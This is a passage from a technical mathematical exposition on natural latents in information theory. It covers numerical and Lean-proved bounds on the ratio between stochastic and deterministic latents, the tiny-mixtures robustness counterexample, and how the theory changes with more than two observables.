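Alfred and Jeremy also searched tables in which the bits are not fair, and tables with three values for each observable. For the three-by-three tables, an outer program varied the joint distribution while an inner one looked for the best stochastic and deterministic latents. Most of the largest ratios were near 1.79. A few were higher, but in those cases the inner search had stopped at a poor local minimum. After tens of hours of automated searching, they had found nothing worse than the fair-bit example, which they called moderately strong evidence for the conjecture.

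The numerical search was weaker evidence about the size of the constant. If the optimizer misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio is too high, but further checking can expose the mistake. Missing the best stochastic latent makes the ratio too low, so the table looks uninteresting. Alfred and Jeremy reported many local optima and said the problem quickly got worse as the tables grew.

We can tell from the figure of 1.79 that the search fell short. As in the previous section, we can add a "blank" value to both observables of any two-by-two table, so that either both are blank or neither is. This gives a three-by-three table with the same ratio, so the worst three-by-three table must have a ratio of at least 1.818.

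A related result suggests that these searches are inherently hard. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, studied Wyner's common information, which is the least information that an exact mediator can carry about the observables. Each value of an exact mediator covers a full rectangle of possible cells in the table. They used this fact to translate a known hard problem, finding the largest rectangle of ones in a table of zeros and ones, into computing Wyner's common information. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate it to within 1/(8N²) bits, where N is the number of possible cells. Filling the empty cells with tiny probabilities does not make the problem easy. The theorem is about exact mediators, so it does not show that minimizing the sum of errors is hard, but the two searches are similar.

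#### Long strings of independent pairs

Larger observables don't always have larger ratios. Suppose X1 and X2 are strings of n bits, made from n independent copies of the noisy pair with q = 0.11. A deterministic latent that treats each bit separately has an error of 0.500 bits per pair. For long strings, one that treats the whole string at once can get close to 0.275, the stochastic optimum.

This follows from the helper problem of Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, in which a helper sees both strings and sends messages that let two observers agree on a summary. The messages and the summary are functions of the two strings. With the helper's messages, each observer can work out the summary, so the message rates bound the summary's redundancy errors as a deterministic latent. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran proved that these rates and the remaining dependence can approach, per pair, the errors of any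 stochastic latent. For example, the summary could be the first string on a long fixed list that has the right proportion of agreements with both observables. The observables determine this choice, which replaces the stochastic latent's noise.

The best stochastic sum for n independent pairs is exactly n times the sum for one pair, so the ratio approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any pair of finite observables without an exact natural latent. The large ratios therefore come from observables like a single noisy bit, where a function is defined on only a few cells.

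### Bounds on C

A single table is enough to prove a lower bound on C, while an upper bound must hold for every finite table. To prove a lower bound, we exhibit one good stochastic latent for the table and check that every function of the pair has a much larger sum of errors. Each function amounts to a way of grouping the table's cells, and there are only 15 groupings for a two-by-two table and 21,147 for a three-by-three table.

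Lorell's theorem of 11 August 2026 gave the first upper bound, 1771. His own tests suggested that the true value was about 1.838, close to Alfred and Jeremy's figure. Others soon improved the upper bound, and at least one participant doubted the estimate:

| Value | Kind of bound | Source | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1771 | Upper | Lorell, 11 August 2026 | Lean proof, which Comparator checked against an independent statement |
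| 698 | Upper | A participant using Anthropic's Fable model, August 2026 | Lean proof, which another participant's model rebuilt |
| 96 | Upper | A later addition to the same Lean project, August 2026 | Announced in the comments as a Lean contribution |
| 1.818 | Lower | Alfred and Jeremy, January 2026 | Numerical peak, easy to check by hand to 1.81 |
| 1.948 | Lower | A participant in the same discussion, August 2026 | Announced in the comments, with a link to a Lean project |

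The status column records how much checking each claim has had. For the bound of 698, a Claude model rebuilt the project from a clean copy and confirmed that the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that 698 applied to an intermediate result, while the project's main theorem still had the weaker bound of 1771. Nobody in the discussion reported a similar check of 96 or 1.948.

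If the lower bound of 1.948 is right, the value of 1.838 that kept recurring in Lorell's tests was specific to the distributions he tried. The worst table would also not consist of two fair bits, because their ratio never exceeds 1.818. The participant who announced the upper bound of 96 was optimistic that a single-digit bound could be proved. Lorell wanted a bound between 2 and 5.

The proof of 698 uses maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2. Maximal correlation also determines when noise stops helping in the noisy-bit example, which happens at q = 1/4, where the correlation between X1 and X2 is 1/2. The formula for the sum of errors shows that if any two observables have a maximal correlation below 1/2, slightly varying a constant latent always increases the sum.

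### Why the errors need to be added

In the previous section's counterexample to separate bounds, the stochastic latent reveals X1 with small probability r and is otherwise blank. Any function that mediates as well as this latent has at least 1/r times the latent's redundancy error.

Convexity explains why this happens. Each latent can be plotted as a point, with its mediation error on the horizontal axis and its total redundancy error on the vertical axis. The constant is at (1−h(q), 0) and the copy of X1 is at (0, h(q)). Varying r gives stochastic latents at every point on the line segment between them. Deterministic latents are functions of the pair and cannot randomize between the two, so they occupy only a few separate points. If the mediation error must be slightly below 1−h(q), the constant is ruled out, and the lowest redundancy error among the remaining deterministic latents is h(q).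 A stochastic latent on the segment can meet the same limit with a redundancy error close to zero.

Adding the errors avoids this problem. The smallest sum on a straight segment is always at one of the ends, so choosing between a constant and a copy by coin flip never gives a smaller sum than the better of the two. A stochastic latent can have a smaller sum than both only if it lies below the segment. For q = 0.11, the middle of the segment is at (0.25, 0.25), while the noisy common value is at about (0.07, 0.21).

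#### Weaker versions with separate errors

The language model that produced the counterexample also produced weaker versions of the claim that the example does not refute. One allows the deterministic latent up to K times the stochastic latent's mediation error, for some fixed K above 1. In the example, the constant latent is then acceptable when r is at most 1 − 1/K, so the redundancy errors differ by a factor of at most K/(K−1). Another version multiplies the mediation errors by a weight w and requires a single constant that works for every w.

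A coin of unknown bias refutes both versions. Let X1 and X2 be the numbers of heads in two batches of n flips, with a uniform prior on the bias. The bias mediates exactly, and its redundancy errors total about 1 bit for any large n. Since K times a mediation error of zero is zero, the first version requires a deterministic latent Γ that also mediates exactly.

Such a latent must have a large error. More heads in one batch always raise the odds of more heads in the other, so in any four cells where two rows cross two columns, the products of the probabilities on the two diagonals differ. X1 and X2 therefore cannot be independent within a group of cells that covers two rows and two columns, and the cells assigned to each value of Γ must lie in a single row or a single column.

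- If it lies within a column, it reveals X2. For someone who knows X1, its description length is log(1/P[x2|x1]).
- If it lies within a row, it reveals X1. For someone who knows X2, its description length is log(1/P[x1|x2]).

With a uniform prior on the bias, every number of heads is equally likely, so the two lengths are equal. Averaging over all the cells shows that the redundancy errors of Γ total at least H(X1|X2), which is also the error of using a copy of X1 as the latent. This bound is about 6.1 bits for batches of 1,000 flips and 11 bits for batches of a million. It grows without limit as the batches get larger, while the error of using the bias as the latent stays at about 1 bit.

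The weighted version fails for the same reason. For any given n, there are only finitely many functions of the pair, and each one that does not mediate exactly has a positive mediation error. If the weight on that error is large enough, all of these functions have a larger weighted sum than a copy of X1. The best deterministic sum is then H(X1|X2), while the weighted sum for the bias is still about 1 bit. Lorell's theorem still gives a constant for each weight, but the constant has to grow with the weight.

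This argument does not cover weights below 1, which make redundancy matter more than mediation. It remains open whether one constant works for all of them.

A third suggestion, which allows a fixed extra mediation error η, is also open, since nobody has published a proof for all observables or a counterexample. In the noisy-bit example, this allowance limits the factor between the redundancy errors to I(X1;X2)/η. In the coin example, rounding the bias finely enough brings the mediation error below η, and the resulting increase in redundancy error does not depend on the length of the batches. In August 2026, the commenter who first asked for separate bounds was considering another weakened version but had not stated it formally.

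## Do approximate natural latents survive small changes in the distribution?

An approximate natural latent survives if every probability changes by only a small fraction of its value. It may not survive a change that makes a rare event common, even if the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is small. This matters for translation between agents, because Wentworth and Lorell (2025) assume that both agents have exactly the same distribution over the observables. Two agents who agree only approximately can have natural latents with almost nothing in common.

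### Rare events

Let X1 and X2 be strings of a million random bits that are independent with probability 1/1024 and equal otherwise. If the latent is a copy of X1, its error is H(X1|X2) ≈ 977 bits. But a guess that X1 equals X2 is wrong less than one time in a thousand. Nearly all of the error comes from those cases, where specifying X1 given X2 takes a million bits.

The large error comes from the choice of latent, because another latent has small errors under the same distribution. Let Λ be the common string when X1 and X2 are equal, and blank otherwise. Given either string, the only uncertainty about Λ is whether it is blank, so each redundancy error is h(1/1024) ≈ 0.011 bits. The mediation error is practically zero, because the strings are almost exactly independent when Λ is blank. Changing the latent in one case in a thousand therefore reduces the sum of errors from 977 bits to 0.022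 bits.

In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell warn that approximate natural latents depend heavily on probabilities near zero. If a rare event takes many bits to describe, a small change in its probability can change an error by hundreds of bits.

### The tiny-mixtures counterexample

Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove that if two agents' distributions are within ε of each other in KL divergence, their natural latents contain the same information to within a fixed multiple of ε. They published a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024).

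X1 and X2 are again strings of a million bits, which we can think of as the input and output of a communication channel. There are two base distributions:

- Under P0 the channel works. X1 is uniformly random and X2 = X1, so the common string is an exact natural latent.
- Under Q0 the channel is broken. X1 and X2 are independent and uniformly random, so a constant is an exact natural latent.

Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken. Each gives the other possibility a probability of 2^(−50):

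```
Alice:  P = (1 − 2^(−50)) P0 + 2^(−50) Q0
Bob:    Q = 2^(−50) P0 + (1 − 2^(−50)) Q0
```

Alice expects the strings to be equal, and any particular pair of equal strings is about 2^50 times as likely under P as under Q, so KL(P ‖ Q) is about 50 bits. Bob expects them to differ, and any particular pair of different strings is about 2^50 times as likely under Q as under P, so KL(Q ‖ P) is also about 50 bits.

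Under P, a copy of X1 mediates exactly, and its only error is H(X1|X2), about a billionth of a bit. Under Q, a constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are therefore very nearly natural, but Alice's copy of X1 contains a million bits about the strings and Bob's constant contains none, so knowing Bob's latent doesn't help determine Alice's.

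For strings of N bits and a mixing weight of 2^(−M), the divergence is about M bits, the latents' errors are about N/2^M bits, and the difference in information is N bits. (The post gives the divergence as 2^(−M) at this point, but its own calculation gives M.) If M = 2 log N, the errors are about 1/N and the divergence is 2 log N. A bound of K times the divergence would require N ≤ 2K log N, which is false for any fixed K once N is large enough.

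The same thing happens when the divergence is far smaller than 50 bits. Suppose both strings are blank except in one draw out of 5,000, when Alice and Bob use P and Q as before. The divergence falls to 0.01 bits. Alice can still use a copy of X1 as her latent, while Bob's latent needs to record only whether the strings are blank. Their latents now differ by 200 bits on average, and the errors are smaller than before.

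### Can Alice and Bob choose better latents?

Alice and Bob could each use the resampled latent X′ from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which is made by redrawing each string from its distribution given the other. Alice's redrawn strings nearly always contain the common string, and Bob's are nearly always unrelated noise. The information in these latents still differs by roughly a million bits. But according to Wentworth and Lorell, Alice and Bob agree on average to within about 100 bits on what each value of X′ implies for the strings. They mainly disagree about which values will occur.

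In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound to the post. For any two distributions P and Q over n observables,

E KL(P[X′|X] ‖ Q[X′|X]) ≤ n KL(P[X] ‖ Q[X]),

where the average is over P. The copies are drawn separately, so the left-hand side is a sum with one term for each copy. By the chain rule, KL(P[X] ‖ Q[X]) is the divergence for all the observables except Xi, plus the term for the copy X′i. Each term is therefore at most the whole divergence.

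No factor smaller than n works for all distributions. They called the factor of n mediocre and expected that it could be much smaller, because the proof ignores the divergence for the other observables, but that divergence can be zero. In the tiny-mixtures example, each string alone is uniformly random under both P and Q, so the left-hand side is 100 bits, the most the bound allows. For larger n, we can compare n uniformly random bits with n bits that are slightly more likely to contain an even number of ones. Any n − 1 of the bits are uniform under both distributions, so the two sides of the bound are equal.

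Alice and Bob can do better with the latent from the start of this section, which is the common string when the strings are equal and blank otherwise. Its errors sum to about 10^(−13) bits under both P and Q, nearly 10,000 times smaller than the errors of the latents in the counterexample, so both agents can use the same rule to compute it from the observables. It still carries a million bits for Alice and almost none for Bob, because he expects it to be blank.

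The post doesn't discuss this latent, but a commenter suggested something close to it. They doubted that a realistic agent would derive one latent for the whole of P, and thought it would more likely derive one for each hypothesis about the channel and assign probabilities to the hypotheses. That works well here because the two strings together reveal whether the channel is working. The example doesn't show that a good shared rule exists when the observables leave this uncertain.

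### A theorem about mixtures

A second post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, followed in August 2024. Its motivating question was what makes a marker's redness the same thing as a car's redness.

Let P be a mixture of distributions P1, ..., Pk with weights α1, ..., αk, and let Λ be a latent with a fixed conditional distribution P[Λ|X]. The theorem states that if Λ is approximately natural over P, and remains so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural over each Pj. If an error is ε over P, the claimed bound on the same error over Pj is ε/αj.

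For redundancy the proof is short. Writing Ej for the average over Pj,

```
I(Λ;X2|X1) = E KL( P[Λ|X] ‖ P[Λ|X1] )
           = Σ αj Ej KL( P[Λ|X] ‖ P[Λ|X1] )
           ≥ Σ αj Ej KL( P[Λ|X] ‖ Pj[Λ|X1] )
```

The last line holds because Pj[Λ|X1] is the best prediction of Λ from X1 when the observables come from Pj. Each term in the final sum is αj times the redundancy error over Pj. The terms can't be negative, so none exceeds ε, which gives the bound. This half of the theorem holds even if we never change the weights.

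#### The mediation condition

For mediation, "remains so when the weights change" has two meanings in the post. The first requires the error to be small for every choice of weights. The theorem then follows immediately, because one choice puts all the weight on a single Pj. The second requires only that the error is small at the actual weights and that its derivative with respect to the weights is zero there.

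The second version is false. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that are always equal under P1 and always different under P2, and let Λ be constant. If each component has weight 1/2, the bits are independent, so the mediation error is zero. If P1 has weight α, the error is 1 − h(α), whose derivative is zero at α = 1/2. This example meets both requirements, but the mediation error is one bit under both P1 and P2.

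The proof uses the letter j for two separate indices, one in an average over the components outside a logarithm and one in a mixture of them inside it, and then mistakenly treats both as the same component. Replies under the post don't mention this mistake. Checking a range of weights would not repair the theorem either, since in the example the error stays below 0.03 bits for every α between 0.4 and 0.6.

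#### What the condition excludes

The first version excludes the latents in the tiny-mixtures counterexample. The table shows the sum of errors, in bits, as the weight of the broken channel Q0 changes. The first column is Alice's distribution and the last is Bob's.

| Latent | Weight 2^(−50) | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1 − 2^(−50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of X1 | 10^(−9) | 500,001 | 1,000,000 |
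| Constant | 1,000,000 | 499,999 | 10^(−9) |
| Common string or blank | 10^(−13) | 2 | 10^(−13) |

A copy of X1 and a constant each have small errors at one end and large errors at the other. The third latent's errors never sum to more than 2 bits, so it passes the test if we allow that much error.

One commenter gave the example of a collection in which 99% of the images show red cars and 1% show red apples. A latent for this collection may do little more than describe cars. If the latent must also work when nearly all the images show apples, it can keep only the features that the cars and apples share, such as redness.

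In the replies under *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, another reader imagined a trading firm that averages several models of the stock market. If "market factors" remain a natural latent however the firm weights the models, each model must account for those factors. The reader asked whether a weighted sum of natural latents is also always natural. It isn't. If both bits are always 0 under P1 and always 1 under P2, a constant latent is exact under each distribution but has a mediation error of 1 bit over an equal mixture of the two.

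### Changes that do little harm

The redundancy argument also applies to an ordinary change of distribution from P to Q that leaves the rule for Λ fixed. If no combination of observable values is more than K times as likely under Q as under P, we can write P as a mixture in which Q has weight 1/K, so the redundancy errors grow by at most a factor of K. In the tiny-mixtures example, K is about 2^50, and the redundancy error of X1 does grow by that factor, from a billionth of a bit to a million bits.

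Mediation needs a stricter condition. The fair bits above show that doubling some probabilities can raise the error from zero to 1 bit. But suppose that no probability changes by more than a fraction δ of its original value. Measuring errors in nats, if the mediation error under P is ε, the error under Q is at most

ε + δ² + δ(ε + √(2ε)).

To prove this, let M be the product that the mediation diagram represents under P. The mediation error under Q is at most KL(Q ‖ M), where both distributions include the latent. KL(Q ‖ M) equals KL(Q ‖ P) plus the average of ln(P/M) over Q. The first term is at most δ². For the second, the average of ln(P/M) over P is ε, and averaging over Q instead changes it by at most δ times the average of |ln(P/M)| over P, which is at most ε + √(2ε) by Pinsker's inequality.

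For example, if every probability changes by at most 1%, a mediation error of 0.01 nats rises to at most 0.0117 nats. Neither this bound nor the one for redundancy appears in the two posts, but both follow from these calculations.

### Are the latents or the divergence at fault?

Wentworth and Lorell noted that P and Q are intuitively very different, so KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. They were reluctant to give it up because they wanted global bounds that would fit the mathematics of thermodynamics. Jensen–Shannon divergence puts P and Q almost as far apart as possible, but in the version with blank strings it is only 0.0002 bits, and the latents still differ by 200 bits. Changing the measure of distance between distributions is therefore not enough to solve the problem if we still measure the difference between latents in bits.

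Several commenters under *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* questioned whether the behaviour is a defect. One imagined a paper with an experiment that decides between two theories of neural activity. The paper might contain little information compared with the brain, but it could change which concepts neuroscientists use. The commenter added that neuroscientists could learn the result from the raw data, the full paper or just the abstract, so the number of bits they receive has no fixed relation to how much they should change their minds. The commenter suggested measuring how close two distributions are by whether similar actions are best under both. Another commenter expected sudden changes, as in phase transitions, but hoped they would be rare.

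The example partly supports this view. Alice and Bob disagree about whether the channel works, so they can reasonably expect different latents. But a moderate KL divergence does not rule out such a disagreement.

In the tiny-mixtures example, Alice and Bob both have excellent approximate latents, and the problem is that the latents don't match. This also differs from the loss of exact latents under small perturbations, although *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a June 2026 post, describes the two problems as essentially the same.

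#### Latents learned from different data

In the comments on the 2024 post, one reader said that we should expect agents trained on mostly similar data to develop the same abstractions, and that the counterexample rules out one way of making this precise. Another replied that real training sets probably don't differ in the way P and Q do. The first answered that agreement about the observables, as measured by KL divergence, still doesn't determine the latent. Neither offered a theorem or an experiment, and no one in the discussion said how many samples would guarantee that two agents' latents are similar.

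Wentworth and Lorell suggested assuming a single true distribution instead of comparing two. Each agent would look for latents that, as far as it could tell from its observations, are approximately natural over that distribution. They did not work out how much data this would take.

They have also pointed to *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, which restates natural latents in algorithmic information theory, where program lengths replace entropies. A commenter objected that the agents in that version still observe the same data. A reviewer of the post found the result interesting but noted that it lacked rigorous examples and any proof that such latents exist.

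## What changes with more than two observables?

With three or more observables, weak and strong redundancy are different conditions, and a natural latent can exist under one but not the other. Weak redundancy admits more latents but gives weaker guarantees, because the bounds that make natural latents unique grow with the number of observables, n. Grouping the observables into two or three chunks avoids this growth, but the resulting latent depends on how we group them.

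### Two fair bits and their parity

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be their parity, which is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ. The possible combinations are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of the bits are independent, but together they determine the third.

If the latent is the whole triple, knowing it leaves no uncertainty about the observables, so the mediation error is zero. Any two bits determine the triple, so H(Λ|X₋ᵢ) = 0 for each i. The triple is therefore an exact natural latent under weak redundancy, even in the deterministic sense, and it carries 2 bits of information.

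Under strong redundancy, P[Λ|x1,x2,x3] must equal both P[Λ|x1] and P[Λ|x2]. Since X1 and X2 can take any pair of values, this distribution must be the same for all four combinations, and Λ carries no information about the bits. Such a latent is no better than a constant, whose mediation error is the total correlation of the observables:

H(X1) + H(X2) + H(X3) − H(X1,X2,X3) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Allowing some redundancy error does not help. The resampling proof for three observables began by showing that ε_med + ε_red is at least I(X2;X3|X1) for every latent, where ε_red is the largest strong redundancy error. Here I(X2;X3|X1) is 1 bit, so no latent has a smaller ε_med + ε_red than the constant latent.

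The block argument for exact latents explains the difference. Exact weak redundancy means that the distribution of Λ stays the same when we change one observable and keep the others. Exact strong redundancy means that it stays the same when we keep one observable and change any of the others. So a weak block connects possible combinations that differ in a single observable, and a strong block connects those that agree on at least one. An exact natural latent of either kind exists if and only if the observables are independent inside every block of that kind. Any two combinations of the parity triple differ in two bits and agree on one, so each combination is its own weak block, but all four belong to one strong block, in which the bits are dependent. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell describe the weak case as independence given deterministic constraints over subsets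 of the variables.

#### Between weak and strong

Intermediate conditions require that the latent can still be recovered after any k observables are removed. Weak redundancy is k = 1 and strong redundancy is k = n − 1. Error-correcting codes, which are sets of strings chosen so that lost bits can be recovered, give examples for values in between. The 7-bit Hamming code allows only 16 of the 128 possible strings, and any two of these differ in at least three places. If we pick one at random and treat its seven bits as observables, any five bits determine the whole string. The string is therefore an exact natural latent for k = 1 and k = 2. From k = 3 onwards, only constants are exactly redundant, and a constant latent has a mediation error of 3 bits.

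### How the errors add up

With n observables there is still one mediation error, but there are n redundancy errors under either the weak or the strong condition. The mediation error also becomes a sum of n − 1 terms, by the chain rule:

I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(X3;X1,X2|Λ) + ... + I(Xn;X1,...,Xn₋₁|Λ).

The total correlation given Λ is at least I(Xi;X₋ᵢ|Λ) for every i, and at most n − 1 times the largest of these. Both bounds can be attained with a constant latent. If the observables are n copies of one fair bit, each shares 1 bit of information with the rest, and the total correlation is n − 1 bits. If they are random bits constrained to have an even number of ones, each still shares 1 bit with the rest, but the total correlation is only 1 bit.

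If all n + 1 errors are at most ε, their sum can be as large as (n + 1)ε. For large n, the latent with the smallest sum of errors may therefore differ from the one whose largest error is smallest. Suppose n random bits contain an even number of ones 99% of the time and are otherwise unconstrained. We can compare two latents under weak redundancy:

- A copy of the whole string has no mediation error, and each of its n redundancy errors is h(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits.
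- A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is 1 − h(0.01) ≈ 0.919 bits.

The copy is better for every n when judged by the largest error, but the constant is better for 12 or more bits when judged by the sum of errors, since twelve errors of 0.081 bits add up to 0.97 bits.

### The theorem for n observables

With two observables, a mediator approximately determines every redund. *Natural Latents: The Math* extends this result to n observables under weak redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call the resulting error bound "somewhat unimpressive" because it grows with the size of the system.

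In the diagrammatic proofs, the number of observables, n, enters the error bounds through the Frankenstein rule. Suppose a distribution approximately satisfies several diagrams, and one ordering of the variables fits all of them. We can then build a new diagram by taking the arrows into each variable from any of these diagrams. The new diagram's error is at most the sum of the original diagrams' errors, so if a proof uses a separate diagram for each observable, its bound includes n sets of errors. This bound can be loose, because a diagram's KL divergence splits into one term per variable, and the rule adds all the diagrams' terms for each variable when the new diagram needs only one of them.

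We can get explicit constants by writing the argument in terms of mutual information. Let Λ be a mediator with error ε_med, and let Γ be a redund with I(Γ;Xi|X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i. We draw Λ and Γ separately given the observables. Then

I(Γ;X|Λ) ≤ (n−1)ε_med + nε_red.

To prove this, write X<i for the observables before Xi and X>i for those after it, and sum over i:

```
I(Γ;X|Λ) = Σ I(Γ;Xi|Λ,X<i)
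         ≤ Σ I(Γ,X>i;Xi|Λ,X<i)
         = Σ I(X>i;Xi|Λ,X<i) + Σ I(Γ;Xi|Λ,X₋ᵢ)
         ≤ (n−1)ε_med + nε_red
```

In the third line, each term I(X>i;Xi|Λ,X<i) is at most the mediation error, and the term for i = n is zero because no observables come after Xn. Each term I(Γ;Xi|Λ,X₋ᵢ) is at most a weak redundancy error, because Λ gives no further information about Γ once we know the observables. For n = 2, the result is the earlier bound for noisy latents. If Γ satisfies the deterministic condition H(Γ|X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε_red, the same right-hand side bounds H(Γ|Λ), and we don't need to draw the latents separately.

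Neither coefficient can be reduced. For n random bits with an even number of ones, the whole string is an exact weak redund carrying n − 1 bits, while a constant carries none of them and has a mediation error of 1 bit. For n independent fair bits, a constant mediates exactly, and the whole string carries n bits with redundancy errors of 1 bit each. Removing the growth with n therefore requires a further assumption.

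Minimality and maximality follow as they did for two observables. If Λ is a weak natural latent, any mediator M with error δ satisfies I(Λ;X|M) ≤ (n−1)δ + nε_red. Any other weak redund Γ with errors at most δ satisfies I(Γ;X|Λ) ≤ (n−1)ε_med + nδ. The theorem in *Natural Latents: The Math* also allows other variables in the system, such as the rest of a gas when the observables are separate chunks of it. These variables must not stop Λ from mediating or add information about Γ beyond what the observables give.

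#### Why strong redundancy removes the n

Under strong redundancy, we can ignore all but two of the observables. The two-observable inequality gives

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

however many other observables there are. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* makes the same point about comparing two agents. Strong redundancy over two or three variables is enough to show that their latents match, so requiring it over all n is far more than the comparison needs.

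Guaranteed translation needs only weak redundancy when Bob's latent must mediate between all n observables. Any n − 1 of the observables together are always an exact mediator, because knowing them leaves only one observable uncertain. If Alice wants every mediator to determine her latent, every set of n − 1 observables must determine it, which is weak redundancy. A single observable usually doesn't mediate between the others, so it need not determine her latent.

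In the parity example, Alice can use the whole triple as her latent. When both errors are zero, the theorem implies that every exact mediator determines all three bits, so her latent is a function of any exact mediator Bob uses. Translation is therefore guaranteed even though no single bit determines her latent. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell adopt strong redundancy but state the translation theorem only for two observables, where the two conditions coincide.

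### Grouping the observables

Suppose we roll a die 1,000 times, with a uniform prior over its possible biases. One roll carries about 0.49 bits of information about the bias, 500 rolls about 15.2 bits, and all 1,000 about 17.7 bits. The table shows the bias's stochastic redundancy errors, in bits, when we divide the rolls into equal chunks. The mediation error is zero in every row.

| Chunks | Rolls per chunk | Weak error per chunk | Weak errors, summed | Strong error per chunk | Strong errors, summed |
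| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 500 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 250 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0036 | 3.6 | 17.2 | 17,200 |

Smaller chunks make the strong errors much worse and the individual weak errors smaller, but the sum of the weak errors hardly changes.

Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two observables of 500 each because their error bound grows with the number of observables. When their September 2025 paper discusses single rolls, it relies on any 999 rolls giving nearly the same estimate of the bias. This is weak redundancy, but the paper's definition requires strong redundancy. Grouping the rolls into halves also removes this mismatch.

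Whether grouping helps depends on which errors are present. Suppose we compare the bias with another latent M that mediates exactly. If we add up the actual redundancy errors, the theorem bounds I(Λ;X|M) by 3.6 bits for single rolls and 4.9 bits for halves, so grouping makes the bound slightly worse. If M instead has a mediation error of 0.1 bits over the single rolls, the theorem multiplies that error by 999 in the single-roll bound, which rises to about 103 bits, while the bound for halves rises only to 5.0 bits.

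#### What grouping costs

After grouping, the latent only has to explain the dependence between chunks. The mediation error over the original observables equals the mediation error between chunks plus the total correlation within each chunk given the latent, and grouping drops the within-chunk terms.

Suppose someone rolls a die 500 times and writes down each result twice. If both copies of a result go into the same chunk, the die's bias still mediates exactly between two chunks of 250 results each. But given the bias, the two copies of each result still share about 2.1 bits on average, so the 500 pairs together have more than 1,000 bits of dependence that the bias doesn't explain. If one chunk contains all the first copies and the other all the second copies, the chunks are identical, and the exact natural latent between them is the full list of 500 results, not the bias.

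The parity triple gives a smaller example. If we separate X1 from the pair (X2,X3), both chunks determine X1 and are independent given it, so X1 is an exact natural latent between them. The same holds for X2 or X3 if we separate that bit from the other two. These three latents are pairwise independent, so two agents who group the same bits differently can have exact natural latents that give no information about each other. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that the agents divide the world into the same observables.

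#### Leaving observables out

We can also use a few observables and ignore the rest. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends on the past only through the current state. Suppose that over T steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest loses nearly all trace of where it started. The conserved component is then an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state T steps later. It does not describe the chain's behaviour from one step to the next, and it may not mediate between neighbouring states, which can still have much else in common.

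### Deterministic latents for any number of observables

Lorell's theorem of August 2026 covers only two observables. Later that month, a commenter on his announcement reported a Lean proof for any number of observables, produced mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In this version, the factor relating the two sums of errors may depend on the number of observables.

Another reader asked whether the proof used the sum of KL errors. The participant confirmed that it did, and while answering noticed that the proof covered only weak redundancy, although they had meant it to cover strong redundancy. They later extended it to strong redundancy and every condition in between, and published it as the Lean project `general_stoch_to_det`. The participant had read the definitions and statements and was satisfied with them, but nobody in the discussion reported an independent check like the one for Lorell's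 theorem.

One participant had expected the extension to more than two observables to be fairly straightforward. Claude Opus 5, the language model that had supplied the counterexample to separate bounds, was more cautious because the proof of C ≤ 698 used methods specific to two variables, including maximal correlation. It said these methods might extend to more observables but cautioned against assuming so. It also expected separate bounds on each error to fail for more observables, as they do for two.

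The announcement gives no formula for the factor, and nobody in the discussion proved that it has to grow with n. For strong redundancy, though, we can use the two-observable theorem to derive a factor that grows linearly with n.

#### A bound for strong redundancy

Let Λ have mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy errors r1, ..., rn, which sum to R. Number the observables so that r1 and r2 are the smallest. Lorell's theorem, applied to X1 and X2 alone, gives a function Γ of these two observables with

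I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C(ε_med + r1 + r2).

We then need to show that Γ also works for the other observables:

1. Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and both nearly determine Γ, so H(Γ|Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2).
2. For every other observable Xi, H(Γ|Xi) ≤ ri + H(Γ|Λ), because X1 and X2 can add at most ri bits about Λ to what Xi gives.
3. Γ mediates between X1 and X2, so it accounts for most of what Λ tells us about the observables: I(Λ;X|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Γ) + r1 + r2.
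4. The mediation error of Γ over all n observables is therefore at most ε_med + H(Γ|Λ) + (n−1)I(Λ;X|Γ).

Since r1 and r2 are the smallest of the n errors, their sum is at most 2R/n. Adding the mediation error and all the redundancy errors of Γ gives

deterministic sum ≤ n(C+1)ε_med + (2C+3)R.

For three or more observables, the best deterministic sum is therefore at most n(C+1) times the best stochastic sum. Only the mediation error has a coefficient that grows with n, so if Λ mediates exactly, the factor is at most 2C + 3 for any number of observables. Later results in the same discussion put C between 2 and 7, so the factor for ten observables is less than 80, or less than 17 if Λ mediates exactly. This argument does not appear in the discussion and nobody has independently reviewed it, but each step uses only the chain rule and results for two observables.

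The argument fails for weak redundancy because two observables may contain no trace of the latent. In the parity triple, any two bits are independent, so applying Lorell's theorem to two of them can give a constant Γ. This Γ is an exact natural latent over the two bits but has an error of 1 bit over all three. Under weak redundancy, the smallest possible factor cannot decrease as n grows, because adding a constant observable leaves every error unchanged. Whether it has to increase is an open question.

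## Can natural latents be arranged in a hierarchy?

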